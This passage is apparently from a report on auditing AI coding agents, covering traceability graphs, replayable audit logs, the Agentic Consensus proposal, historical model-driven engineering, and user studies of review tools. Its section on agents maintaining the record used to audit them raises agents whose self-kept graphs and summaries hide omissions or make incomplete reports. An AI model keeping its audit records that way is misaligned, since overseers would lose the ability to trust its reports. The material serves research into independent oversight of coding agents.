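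Anyone can then replay the log by starting from an empty audit, applying the events in order and comparing the hash of the result with the recorded one. If the log contains a serious finding about logins and the final report lists it as minor, the hashes won't match. The replay doesn't run the model again, so it works even though agents' sessions usually can't be repeated. But it only confirms that the state of the audit follows from the accepted events. It will still succeed if the code has changed completely since the audit, which Assay's hashes are meant to detect.

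ESAA-Security divides an audit into 26 tasks, with 95 checks in 16 areas such as authentication and the handling of secrets. This lets a reader see which areas the agents examined, whereas a model simply asked to look for vulnerabilities may skip some without mentioning it. The checks come from written playbooks, though, and dos Santos Filho acknowledges that weak playbooks would produce weak audits, even if they were well documented. There are no results yet, but the planned evaluation would use at least two repositories and compare the system with a simple prompt and with the same checklist without the log.

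## Making the graph the primary record and deriving the code from it

In every method described so far, the code comes first, and a tool builds a graph from the code or from a log. Agentic Consensus, the April 2026 proposal by Wang and colleagues, reverses this order. People and agents first agree on a change to the graph, and an agent then rewrites the code to match the graph.

### The original proposal

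The first version describes a project by four things:

- *I*, the intent, meaning what people want from the software;
- *C*, the consensus graph, a typed property graph of structural commitments (things the rest of the software has to respect, such as interfaces, dependencies and rules that must always hold);
- *A*, the artefacts, such as code and configuration files;
- *E*, the evidence, which links test runs and other results to the claims in *C*.

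Agents run two operators that connect the graph and the code. Φ (phi) takes the graph and the existing code and produces code that implements the graph. Ψ (psi) recovers a graph from code. If the company added the claim "`core` keeps time zones" to its graph, Φ would edit the code accordingly. If Ines edited the code by hand, Ψ would propose matching changes to the graph.

Because different commitments can lead to the same code, Ψ often can't infer a single change with certainty. It therefore returns several candidate changes with uncertainty scores. Wang and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty as *H*(*C* | *I*), the entropy of the graph given the intent. By the usual definition, two equally likely readings of a request give one bit of entropy, while a split of 95% to 5% gives about 0.29 bits. When the entropy is high, the system should ask a question instead of silently picking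 a reading.

The system also measures how far the graph and the code have drifted apart:

*d*(*C*, Ψ(Φ(*C*, *A*)))

Φ produces code from the graph. Ψ recovers a graph from that code, and *d* is the distance between the recovered graph and the original. Suppose *d* is the share of edges that occur in only one of the two graphs. The five-module application has four `DEPENDS_ON` edges, so if Ψ missed the dynamic import in `auth`, *d* would be 1/4. Wang and colleagues' system raises a warning when *d* exceeds a threshold, so the graphs don't have to match perfectly.

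Computer scientists call such two-way mappings bidirectional transformations, and they often require two conditions:

```
Ψ(Φ(C, A)) = C        going from graph to code and back returns the same graph
Φ(Ψ(A), A) = A        if nobody has changed the graph, the code stays as it is
```

The discrepancy *d* covers only the upper condition. The lower one protects code that somebody wrote or corrected by hand. A generator that rewrites a file every time it runs could have a discrepancy of zero and still erase Ines's work.

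Wang and colleagues would let small changes bypass the graph, and let new projects begin with a partial graph and tighten it later. They consider recovering the full graph of a large old codebase impossible, so Ψ would cover the critical modules first and mark the rest as uncertain.

### One change through the full cycle

The revised paper appeared in October 2026 under a new title, *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer*. It gives the example of a platform whose agents reach outside services through connectors. Old connectors use a workspace token, a credential that gives access to everything in a customer's workspace. The company is replacing it with credentials that cover only the current task. Version 42 of its project record contains a rule requiring the new credentials and a temporary exception for two named connectors that still need the token.

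In the paper, an agent working from an older branch of the code adds a third connector. Suppose this began when somebody asked for a link to the company's calendar. The request can be read in at least two ways, since the new connector could follow the rule or the company could extend the exception to cover it. Someone with authority over credentials chooses the rule, and the graph gains a node for the connector and a claim that it uses only task-level credentials.

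Φ now produces the code. The connector loads its credential provider dynamically, so its source doesn't show which provider it will get. It could be the new broker, which issues credentials for one task, or the old helper, which hands out the workspace token. All the tests pass, but they would pass with either provider because they run against a mock of the credential system that approves every request.

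Ψ then tries to recover the graph. Static analysis finds the provider's interface but not the provider. One recorded run suggests that the connector used the workspace token, but it comes from an earlier version of the code. If Ψ relied on the tests alone, it might conclude that the connector follows the rule. Wang and colleagues require it to return at least two candidates, which in made-up notation could look like this:

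```
candidate 1:   calendar --GETS_CREDENTIALS_FROM--> task broker
candidate 2:   calendar --GETS_CREDENTIALS_FROM--> workspace-token helper
unobservable:  which provider loads in the deployed system
stale:         the recorded run, from an earlier version
```

The discrepancy is zero if candidate 1 is true, because candidate 1 matches the intended graph, and nonzero if candidate 2 is true. Since the discrepancy depends on which candidate is true, it can't be used to decide between them. The claim stays contested, and the system blocks the change.

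The company could decide between the candidates by logging which provider issues each credential, or by running the current connector and having it attempt something the task doesn't permit. If the platform blocks the attempt, that supports candidate 1, and an authorised person can approve the change. If the attempt succeeds, the agent has to fix the code, or somebody has to openly grant another exception.

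Wang and colleagues wrote this example to specify how a system should behave when it can't observe something. Their software can't yet recover candidates like these.

### What the revised version changed

The revised proposal no longer requires a graph. It defines a contract, a minimum set of records that a system can keep in a graph, a ledger or a Git workflow. People may maintain the links between claims and code by hand. The code remains part of the record, since each committed change contains the code diff along with the claims, the evidence and the human decision. If the code and claims disagree, the system records a conflict for someone with authority to resolve or waive, rather than automatically treating either as correct.

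The contract has five kinds of record:

| Record | Main contents | For the calendar connector |
|---|---|---|
| Intent map | The request, possible readings, questions asked and the reading chosen | "Link our calendar"; follow the rule or extend the exception |
| Claim | A commitment with its status, versions and links to code | Uses only task-level credentials (contested) |
| Evidence | A check, its outcome, the code version and whether it is still current | Tests passed, against a mock |
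| Proposal | The version it started from, intended and actual changes, conflicts and open questions | New connector; provider unknown |
| Decision | The outcome, who decided, under which policy and why | Blocked until somebody runs a better test |

The intent map keeps the original request beside the readings of it, which a language model may have written. An auditor can then check whether the model left out an obvious reading.

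Separating proposals from decisions lets an agent prepare all the documentation for a change without being able to approve it. A decision establishes that somebody allowed the change, but it doesn't establish that the change's claims are true. If that person later reverses the decision, the system keeps the old decision, adds a new one, and rechecks which evidence still applies.

Wang and colleagues built a review tool called Consensus Control, which ten people later tried. It keeps all five records and rejects proposals based on an outdated version. However, its two-way path between commitments and code covers only one kind of change, replacing the module named in a Python import line. In the demonstration, a file called `checkout.py` gets a value from a new place:

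```
from legacy.billing import RATE      # before
from billing.pricing import RATE     # after
```

Φ made this edit in a separate commit. Ψ then recovered three facts from the diff: the file, the old module and the new module. The discrepancy is the share of these facts that don't match, or one if Ψ recovers nothing. Here it was zero. The project's tests also passed, and the tool left the approval to a person. This shows that the cycle can work for a change that a simple parser can read, which is still very far from recovering a codebase's commitments.

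### Why zero discrepancy doesn't prove correctness

The three facts don't include the value of `RATE`, so if the new module contained a different rate, customers would pay the wrong price and the discrepancy would still be zero. More detailed comparisons would reduce this problem, but no graph records everything the code does.

Adding detail doesn't help when both operators make the same mistake. Suppose a translator believes that the French verb *vendre* means "to buy", when it actually means "to sell". She translates "we buy gold" into French and later translates her French sentence back. She gets "we buy gold" again, even though her French sentence means "we sell gold".

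Something similar could happen to `core`. Suppose the graph contains the claim "`core` returns the time of an event", and the model interprets "time" as clock time without a zone. Φ writes a function that drops time zones. Ψ, using the same model, describes that function as returning the time of an event. The recovered graph is identical to the original, even though expired logins still get through.

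The two operators need to be independent, just as people who rebuild a product to check it do. If one model does both jobs and repeats its own mistakes, the comparison can't reveal them.

In the import demonstration, Ψ used ordinary program analysis, which isn't affected by a language model's misunderstandings but can't check a claim about the meaning of "time". Wang and colleagues leave correctness to independent rules and policy checks. To prevent inflated scores, they require the project to settle what it will compare before recovering the graph, and they include claims that Ψ can't observe when calculating coverage. Otherwise, labeling difficult claims unobservable could improve a system's score.

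### What happened when models came first

Software engineers have tried before to make something other than code the primary record. In model-driven engineering, developers describe a system in precise models, often diagrams, and may generate some or all of the code from them. In 2001 the Object Management Group, a standards body, published its version, model-driven architecture, which treated models as the primary artefacts of development. Many developers drew their models in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams.

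Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield (2014), in *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering*, surveyed 450 practitioners and interviewed 22 more. Some form of modelling was widespread, but companies rarely generated whole systems, and only two interviewees were using model-driven architecture. Reported productivity effects ranged from a 27% loss to an 800% gain. Most companies gained 20% to 30%, but training and reorganisation could easily cancel out a gain of that size. Most participants liked the approach, so the results for everyone who tried it may be worse.

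Use was much lower in a sample that wasn't selected for enthusiasm about models. For *UML in Practice*, Petre (2013) interviewed one engineer from each of 50 companies. Thirty-five of the engineers didn't use UML, and three generated code from it. Eleven used it informally for as long as it helped, then threw the diagrams away. One produced diagrams afterwards to satisfy managers or customers, and none had adopted UML wholeheartedly.

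An auditor needs a record that still matches the code, whereas developers can reasonably discard a diagram once it has helped them think. *Perceptions of Software Modeling* (Forward and Lethbridge, 2008) reports a survey of 113 practitioners, many of whom thought model-centred work was easier in principle. According to Petre's account of the survey, 68% agreed that keeping the model up to date with the code was a problem, a higher share than for any other difficulty. Petre also cites a survey that found few teams had a systematic way of keeping the two consistent.

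The drift starts when developers fix bugs in the generated code instead of the diagram. Suppose a team generates `report` from a diagram, and a customer then finds a bug. Fixing the code takes ten minutes. Fixing the diagram may take longer, and the diagram may have no way to express the fix. So a developer edits the code, which leaves the diagram wrong, and the fix disappears if anyone generates the code again. One practitioner quoted in *Evidences of the mismatch between industry and academy on modelling language quality* (2016) complained of being able to generate code only once for this reason. After the first manual edit, the code is the primary record in practice, whatever the team's official method.

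Round-trip tools were supposed to prevent this by carrying edits in the code back into the model. Another practitioner quoted there blamed the lack of good round trips for the slow adoption of models. Round trips are hard because a model leaves out details on purpose. Many programs fit the same diagram, so a tool that generates code has to add the missing details, and a tool that reads code has to select which details belong in the diagram. Ambiguity added to the difficulty, according to ACM Queue, since people could also read the same diagram differently.

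Forcing developers to use the model didn't reliably help. Whittle and colleagues describe a company that made a commercial modelling tool compulsory. The tool didn't fit how the developers worked, so they modified it, altered the generated code and bypassed the tool when they had to. In another case, generated code was so hard to read that certifying it for government use cost eight times as much. Readability also matters for any auditor who will have to read the code that Φ generates.

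The companies that succeeded with this approach mostly wrote small languages for narrow subjects they knew well, sometimes in as little as two weeks, and used them to generate the repetitive parts of a system. A printer manufacturer said that, after ten years of this, software no longer delayed its new products. *An Exploratory Study of Forces and Frictions affecting Large-Scale Model-Driven Development* (2012) reports that General Motors also used models extensively, but identifies five kinds of friction in the tools. In a narrow subject, a model can contain nearly everything that varies between products, so developers have less reason to edit the generated code.

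### Whether agents solve the upkeep problem

Wang and colleagues answered the comparison with UML in the first version of their paper. They argue that earlier tools needed people to maintain a second record, and people stopped because it was too much work. Agents would do that work instead by running Φ and Ψ continuously, which removes the reason the old models went out of date.

This is a good answer to upkeep, the problem that practitioners complained about most. Current models can read a diff and update some claims cheaply, and an agent won't skip the task because of a deadline unless somebody tells it to. But developers also objected to ambiguous notation and poor generated code. Keeping the graph up to date also helps little if nobody consults it, and in a 2002 survey that Petre cites, 30% of those who avoided UML said they saw no benefit in it.

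A more serious objection is that the agent would maintain the record used to audit it. When accountants check a company's books, they compare them with bank statements, because the clerk who keeps the books can't write those. If one agent writes the code, updates the graph and recovers a second graph from the code, the code and both graphs can agree and still be wrong. This can happen even with an honest agent, since one that never looked at `auth` would leave `auth` out of the graph for the same reason it left it out of its tests.

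Wang and colleagues have a partial reply. If an agent invents a commitment, the graph will contain a claim that no evidence supports, and a query will find it. A query can't find a commitment the agent omits, because the graph contains no claim about it. In the revised paper, they call for independent correctness and security checks and warn that a polished review screen can inspire false confidence when the links behind it are incomplete.

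The history of modelling therefore supports the prediction that, when coding agents write software, a second record will drift from the code unless checks independent of the record's author keep the two in agreement. Such a check might be a parser that reads imports, a test the agent can't edit, or a log kept by the hosting platform. A person's approval also counts if they looked at more than the agent's summary.

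Drift may be harder to notice when an agent maintains the graph. An abandoned UML diagram often looked out of date because it showed modules that no longer existed. A graph that an agent updates after every commit would look current even where it was wrong. Nobody has measured how accurate such a graph stays over months of real development. The available evidence comes from proposals and from systems that build a program once.

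### Versioning reasons instead of lines

In The Phoenix Architecture's *Provenance Is the New Version Control* (2026), software engineer Chad Fowler argues that earlier attempts to link requirements to code failed because the software didn't depend on the links, so people had to maintain them as an extra chore. To solve this upkeep problem, he would instead make the links a required input to the generator that produces the code. The links then can't drift from the code, he says, the way a description can.

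His example is a function that checks email addresses. The requirement is to accept ordinary addresses with exactly one @ sign. The plan is to use a simple pattern and no outside library. A graph stores the requirement, the plan and the code as linked nodes, each with a hash of its content:

```
requirement: accept addresses with exactly one @
   └─> plan: simple pattern, no outside library
          └─> code: the checking function
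```

Later the company also wants to accept internationalised domain names, which can contain letters such as ü. Somebody changes the requirement, and the plan and code that depend on it change too. The history records the reason for the change as well as the altered lines. The hash of the whole graph serves as the component's version, much as Assay's cone hash covers a module and everything below it.

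An auditor would want such a history, but the hash identifies only the reasons, not the program. Fowler concedes that a generator may produce different code from the same graph, and that agents make assumptions they don't record. So a graph can be incomplete and still produce code, because the model fills the gaps. If the graph for `core` had no claim about time zones, the generator could keep them in one run and drop them in the next, and the version hash would be the same.

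Fowler's *The Specification Is Not a Document* (The Phoenix Architecture, 2026) addresses this problem by proposing that teams occasionally delete a component and regenerate it from the recorded knowledge. If the new version lacks something that users relied on, the record was incomplete. This can reveal missing knowledge that a page of documentation never would, but only if somebody notices the difference. Regenerating `core` would reveal the missing claim only if a test or a user tried an expired login from another time zone. Fowler also notes that if nobody regenerates a component for ten years, its record goes unchecked during that time.

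The later essay also limits what an agent may add to the record. If a model infers from an incident report that a timeout went from twelve seconds to seven, it can store this as an observation with a source. Fowler lets only people decide whether every future version must use seven seconds. In January he had called the information needed to recreate a component its source of truth. By August he no longer wanted any single representation to have that role. Agentic Consensus also moved away from one master record within the year. Fowler's essays are arguments and contain no measurements.

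### Graphs that exist before the code

Two research systems build a graph first and then write code from it. *Agint* (Chivukula, Somasundaram and Somasundaram, 2025) describes a compiler that turns a request into a graph of small tasks. Each node passes through six stages: plain text, typed inputs and outputs, a formal specification, a function outline, a mixture of code and model calls, and ordinary code. Users can run an unfinished graph because a model stands in for the parts that have no code yet.

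The compiler looks only at a node's neighbours when refining it, so several models can work at once. This also makes each step easier to inspect than one large edit. But Agint's types are limited to text, whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and lists of these. A timestamp would have to be text or a number, and its type would be the same with or without a time zone. Chivukula and colleagues have tested mainly graphs with hundreds of nodes and give no benchmark results.

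There is more evidence on AuditCoder, which Huang, Zhou and Lyu (2026) tested on short Python problems. Before any code exists, a planner divides the problem into parts and gives each one a permanent identifier, a goal and a contract stating what it receives and what it must return. Agents then write the code for each part. An ownership map assigns every function and piece of connecting code to exactly one part of the plan, so a reviewer can trace a line of code to the commitment it was meant to fulfil.

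When a test fails, fixed rules determine which parts the system may edit, based on the error and earlier findings. If the evidence doesn't identify specific parts, the system leaves the program unchanged. Otherwise it rewrites only the chosen parts and runs the same tests again. It accepts the repair only if the results improve, and otherwise restores the old version. This limit on edits is much tighter than the limits most coding agents work under, and an auditor can check afterwards whether the system followed it.

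Huang and colleagues audited the records of one run on 200 problems:

| What they checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Records with code, a contract, input sources and a check result all filled in | 97.25% on average |
| Graphs with valid links and a complete order of steps | 185 of 200 |
| Contracts that matched the code's function names and parameters | 480 of 490 |
| Failing programs for which the system chose parts to repair | 44 of 52 |
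| Repairs that then passed held-out tests | 30 of 44 |
| Repairs accepted or undone according to the rules | 44 of 44 |

The 97.25% measures only how complete the records are. A record counts as complete even if its check result is "reject", and the checks on individual parts were a language model's judgements rather than test runs. The next two rows bear more directly on the prediction. One system had produced the graph and the code within minutes of each other, and nobody else had edited them since. Even so, 15 graphs had structural faults and ten contracts didn't match their code. Simple programs were able to find these errors because they didn't rely on the model's judgement.

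Agreement between names and parameters is weak evidence of how code behaves, so Huang and colleagues also planted one fault in each of 100 working programs. AuditCoder chose an area to repair in 93 of them, and manual inspection found the fault in 88 of those areas. It repaired 85 of the programs, while CodeSim and MapCoder, which have no ownership map, repaired 87 and 86. The map didn't lead to more repairs, but it left a record of what the system was allowed to change and why.

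That permission could allow large changes to the program. The chosen area averaged 22% of the graph's nodes, but accepted repairs changed about 56% of the lines in the final program. An auditor who saw only that the agent had edited a fifth of the plan would greatly underestimate how much of the program had changed.

Huang and colleagues also print one record in detail. The task is to arrange the numbers from 1 to *N* so that the longest rising or falling sequence you can pick out, in order, has exactly *K* numbers. With five numbers, no such sequence can have six, and the record lists this case as impossible. But the code shown for the feasibility check tests only whether *K* × *K* is at least *N*, so it would accept this case, because 36 is more than 5. Huang and colleagues point this out and add that code left out of the illustration might handle it. Although the part has an identifier,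 a contract, an owner and a check result, a reader still has to work through the arithmetic to find the mistake.

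## What reviewers gain from linked records

AuditCoder links every piece of code to a part of the plan, but in the printed example a reader still had to find the mistake. Creating and maintaining links takes work, even if agents do it, so it matters how much the links help the people who use them. The oldest evidence comes from requirements traceability, the practice of linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

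### Maintenance with and without links

Suppose requirement R7 of the web application is to reject expired logins. With traceability, R7 has links to the login code in `auth`, the timestamp function in `core` and the login tests. A developer changing how logins expire can follow the links to all three. Without the links, she has to search, and a search for "login" or "expired" wouldn't find a function in `core` that only reads timestamps. A reviewer of the agent's edit could also follow the links back from the timestamp function to R7 and realise that the edit affects logins.

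Mäder and Egyed (2015), in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability*, measured how much such links help. They asked 71 people to redo real maintenance tasks from two projects that others had developed, a scheduling program and a health-records system. Participants had links for only half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so the results would depend less on programming skill. They solved 461 tasks in all, according to the software vendor itemis.

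With links, people worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions, a large effect for a controlled experiment. But they sketched their solutions on paper, and a sketch mostly shows whether someone found the right places to change, not whether the finished code would work. The 24% also excludes the time needed to create the links. The participants had no coding agents, and developers today can ask a model to find the relevant code, which may have reduced the advantage of links.

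Mäder and Patrick Rempel then looked for an effect on defects in medium-sized and large open-source projects. For each component, they measured how far the existing links supported a given development activity and compared this with its number of defects. Mäder's summary of the study, *The benefits of traceability during software implementation* (2015), reports that traceability had a statistically significant effect on the defect rate, but doesn't give the size of the effect. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because links weren't assigned to components at random. A careful team may keep better links and also make fewer mistakes.

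### What aviation requires

Some industries don't leave the matter to developers. Rempel (2016), in *Continuous Assessment of Software Traceability*, lists safety standards that explicitly demand traceability, including DO-178C, which aviation authorities apply to software in aircraft. For the most critical software, DO-178C requires two chains of links that an auditor can follow in both directions:

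```
system requirement <-> high-level requirement <-> low-level requirement <-> source code

requirement <-> test case <-> test procedure <-> test result
```

High-level requirements describe what the software has to do, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. Reviewers can follow the links from requirements to find any that nobody has implemented or tested, and follow them back from the code to find code that no requirement calls for. Software whose failure would be less dangerous needs fewer of these links.

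Developers sometimes have to add a requirement that doesn't follow from any higher one. DO-178C calls this a derived requirement, and developers have to give a reason for it and pass it on to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. The coding agent added such a requirement when it decided that timestamps need no time zone. In an aviation project, somebody should have recorded that as a derived requirement, and a safety assessor could then have asked about logins. But this works only if the author notices that they are making a decision.

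### What links cost and how they decay

People create most links by hand, and their mistakes often go unnoticed. Rempel describes an analysis of documents that manufacturers sent to the US Food and Drug Administration to get medical devices approved. All the manufacturers had tried to follow the agency's guidance on traceability, but almost all the submissions had serious faults, such as missing links, redundant links, and links so coarse or so fine that their purpose was unclear. These companies needed the agency's approval to sell their products, so ordinary software projects probably do worse.

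Many projects don't create links at all. Delater and Paech (2013), in *Tracing Requirements and Source Code During Software Development*, attribute this to the extra effort. *When Traceability Goes Awry* (2022) describes a research project with a large telecommunications company in which missing links between requirements and tests delayed the work.

Links also go out of date. If somebody moves the timestamp function to another file, the link from R7 points to the wrong place until it is corrected. In safety-critical software, the cost of reassessing everything can be so high that companies avoid changing a certified product, a problem engineers call the Big Freeze. Agents could make maintaining the links much cheaper, though their links would still need independent checks.

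For audits of coding agents, this research supports only the prediction that correct links will help reviewers who would otherwise have to search for the information. The experiment compared having links with having none, so there is no reason yet to expect a graph to help more than a plain list of the same links.

### The same facts in three formats

Wang and colleagues tested the second half of this prediction in August 2026 with ten researchers and developers who had used coding agents. The study accompanied Consensus Control, their review tool for Agentic Consensus.

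Each participant reviewed two proposed changes. One would have exposed private fields in a public export. The other started from an outdated version, set a batch limit too high and needed new tests. A good reviewer would have stopped both. The facts of each case came in three text formats:

| Format | Contents | Size of the material for six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Source fragments | Five facts about the request, the policy, the proposed change, the test results and the owner | 9.6 KiB |
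| Ledger | The same five facts as records, with links to their sources and three fixed checks, such as whether the evidence belongs to the version under review | 13.4 KiB |
| Ledger with graph paths | Everything in the ledger, plus an index of connected records and twelve paths of two steps each | 22.3 KiB |

Wang and colleagues compared hashes to confirm that all three formats contained the same facts. If reviewers have different facts, we can't tell from their results whether the graph itself made a difference. Suppose one reviewer of the `core` change receives only the diff, and another receives a graph with an edge from `auth` to `core`. The second is more likely to think of logins, but the sentence "`auth` depends on `core`" might have helped just as much.

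Participants had to identify the constraints that applied, judge whether the evidence was enough for approval, choose what should happen next and name who had the authority to decide. Members of the research team scored the answers without knowing which format or participant each came from. An answer counted as correct only if all four parts were right.

With ten people and two cases, each format had 20 answers. The source fragments scored 18, the ledger 20 and the ledger with paths 20. Both lost points came from one participant, who labelled the evidence "adequate" in both cases, meaning adequate for rejecting the change. Under the scoring rules, the label meant adequate for approving it. Both answers correctly asked for repairs. If the answers are scored by their reasoning, all three formats get 20 out of 20. No participant in any format approved a change that needed stopping.

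### Why a perfect score settles little

When nearly every answer is right, a test can't show which format is better. If one format led reviewers to answer wrongly 10% of the time, twenty independent answers would still all be correct about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). The answers here weren't independent, since they came from ten people and two cases, so the study is less informative than one with twenty independent answers.

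The task was also unusually easy. Each participant saw the same two cases in all three formats, and had already answered both in an earlier trial, in which all 60 answers received full credit. Nobody had told them the correct answers, but they had had plenty of time to think. Wang and colleagues rotated the order of the formats, which spreads the effect of practice evenly but doesn't make the cases harder. Both cases were changes that reviewers should block, so the comparison couldn't show whether some format leads people to block good changes. In the earlier trial, all ten participants approved all three acceptable changes.

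More importantly, somebody had already found the five relevant facts and summarised them. Giving everyone the same facts makes the comparison fair, but it also removes the search, and most of the benefit in Mäder and Egyed's experiment probably came from saving people a search. The participants seem to have wanted the original material. In their feedback on the earlier trial, all ten wanted to see the diff or pull request and the results of test runs, and nine wanted the records of approvals and exceptions. In a harder test, reviewers would have to find the facts themselves in a real repository, with and without a graph.

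The comparison presented graph paths as lists of record identifiers, not in a graphical interface, so the result doesn't indicate whether seeing a dependency on a screen and clicking through it helps. The study also has no figures for how long people took. The durations in the paper, with medians between 114 and 157 seconds, are for automated runs through six cases. Participants rated their mental demand, and the medians were nearly the same for all three formats (48.3, 47.1 and 47.9 on a scale from 0 to 100).

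### Three days of everyday use

The same ten people also used the Consensus Control tool for three days on their own projects. In one recorded review, of a quiz game, the agent had changed 17 files, and one of its commitments was that every question has exactly three hints. Beside this commitment, the tool displayed notes on three relevant places in the code. According to the notes, the function that generates hints adds missing ones but lets extra ones through, and the page shows whatever it receives. Together, the notes suggest that a question could appear with four hints, which a reviewer could easily overlook in a diff of 17 files. The tests hadn't run yet, so the tool had disabled the approval button.

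Afterwards the participants compared the tool with their usual way of working with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They rated six statements on a five-point scale:

| Compared with the usual workflow | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Better understanding of the change | 7 of 10 |
| Clearer whether the change matches the intent | 10 of 10 |
| Easier to judge the evidence | 10 of 10 |
| Clearer who is responsible for approval | 6 of 10 |
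| Lower mental effort | 0 of 10 |
| Faster decisions | 4 of 10 |

All ten gave a neutral answer on mental effort, so they didn't find the tool more tiring either. In their comments, they weighed easier access to context against the work of maintaining the records, a trade-off that has limited traceability for decades.

These ratings are for the whole tool, which combines an intent map, claims, evidence, approval rules and several kinds of display, so they don't show which of these helped. The participants also knew which tool was the new one. Their agreement on intent and evidence is encouraging, but it reflects only their impressions. Wang and colleagues did not check whether people made better decisions in those three days.

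### EvoGraph and the developer's own history

Exarhakos and colleagues ran a more controlled test of EvoGraph, their plugin that links code changes to prompts. Twenty participants each spent 25 minutes extending a small web application with EvoGraph and 25 minutes extending a different one with an ordinary chat assistant. The researchers varied the order and called the tools "v1" and "v2" to avoid hinting at which one they had built.

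With EvoGraph, participants reported a significantly lower workload, and especially less frustration. They found it easier to try alternatives and to trace where a change came from. However, they didn't find it significantly easier to review their earlier prompts, a task close to what an auditor would do.

It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the links. In the chat assistant, going back to an earlier state erased everything after it, and one participant lost working code that way. In EvoGraph, people could return to any earlier state and keep the rest. A plain list of saved versions might have given them much of the same benefit. The differences between the tools were also larger in the second task than in the first, perhaps because people rate a tool differently once they have another to compare it with.

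The feature closest to auditing was a review mode that coloured each line by whether a person or the AI had written it and linked the line to its prompt. Participants hardly used it. The tasks were short, and the AI had written most of the code anyway. Exarhakos and colleagues didn't measure code quality. The study therefore shows that a history graph can make work more pleasant for the person directing the AI, who already knows what they asked for. It doesn't show whether the graph helps someone who reviews the change later and may not know what was asked for.

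The lower workload with EvoGraph contrasts with the neutral ratings for Consensus Control. One likely reason is that EvoGraph records most of its history automatically, while Consensus Control users had to maintain records themselves, but the studies are too different to be sure.

### From a claim to its evidence

Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) describe LEDGER, a tool for reviewing a coding agent's work afterwards. It runs beside the agent, saves the session log and builds a graph in three layers. The bottom layer is the log itself, which an ordinary program splits into messages, commands and results. A language model then groups these records into single pieces of work, such as a command with its output, and groups those into phases, such as inspecting, editing and checking. The model also adds typed edges, so that a reviewer can start from the agent's final claim and work back to the evidence.

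In one example, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for graphs. The function finds a shortest path that visits given points in order. It passed its first tests. Only then did the agent check how similar functions treat points that don't exist. It added a guard for that case and a test for the guard, and ran the tests again. In LEDGER's terms, part of the graph would look roughly like this:

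```
new function --checked_by--> first test run  --supports--> final claim
guard        --checked_by--> second test run --supports--> final claim
```

The final diff contains one finished function, and the agent reported one passing run in its closing message. A reviewer can tell from the graph which test covered which behaviour, and that the agent added the guard later.

Kim and colleagues present two such examples. They didn't compare reviewers who had the graph with reviewers who didn't, so its benefit is still untested. They also warn that the model's groupings and edges can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the interface keeps the original log available, and they describe the graph as an aid to auditing, not a source of truth.

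Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes a stricter design for official decisions that people prepare with AI. A program rejects any claim that has no link to evidence, unless its author has marked it as an assumption for a person to approve. Every other claim is therefore linked to evidence, but that evidence may still be poor. Moghaddam illustrates the design with worked examples but does not test it with users.

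### How people review agents' changes

Linked records can help only if somebody follows the links. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that people visibly took part in reviewing only 15.9% of agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. The true share is probably higher, since some maintainers may read a change without commenting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research showing that even people who visibly take part are often steering the agent rather than independently checking its code.

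*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that when people review AI-generated code, the review takes 11.8% more rounds of exchange than for human-written code. How the agent describes its work may also affect the review. In *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) compared five agents and found that their description styles correlated with reviewers' engagement, response times and merge rates. But the agents also differ in code quality, so the descriptions may not be the cause.

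There is better evidence that a single provenance fact can change what a reviewer does. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues of 28 developers, who did not reliably recognise machine-generated code on their own. When told that the code was generated, they searched and verified more, and repaired it better. A label was enough to produce this effect without a graph, though the developers also had the time and tools to investigate.

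Estes and colleagues plan a more direct experiment. Reviewers of real agent-written changes will see the diff alone, the raw session log, or a short summary with links to the log. The main measure will be how often they approve an incorrect change, which neither the EvoGraph study nor the Consensus Control questionnaire measured.

### What AI reviewers gain from the session log

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) already ran a similar experiment with AI reviewers for *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*. They collected 339 agent-written solutions to 113 programming tasks, along with the session logs, and had a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, review each solution with different amounts of information. They measured recall, the share of 882 known problems that the reviewer found.

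One of their cases shows how a log can help. An agent extended cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects. Developers can register their own conversion functions, and the agent wrote in a message that its new code would still use them. The reviewer tested this claim by registering a function that always returns 999 and running the new code. It returned 1, so the agent's assumption was wrong. A reviewer could likewise have tested the claim in `session-77` that nothing needs time zones.

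| What the reviewer received besides the diff and repository | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% |
| The full session log | 25.87% |
| The agent's messages | 29.03% |
| An evidence-linked map of the session | 30.35% |

The full log helped only a little, and in two of the six combinations of coding agent and review software it didn't help at all. Selecting or organising the material helped more. This fits the prediction, since a reviewer with a raw log still has to search it. The linked map outperformed the plain messages by only 1.3 percentage points, and the messages used fewer tokens in all six combinations.

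A model produced the known problems by comparing each solution with a reference solution that the coding agents hadn't seen, so they are not quite an independent standard. To check the method, Luo and colleagues applied it to 100 human-written pull requests, where it recovered about 81% of the concerns that human reviewers had raised. The small difference between map and messages might not appear with other reviewers or tasks. Even with the map, the AI reviewer missed about 70% of the problems.
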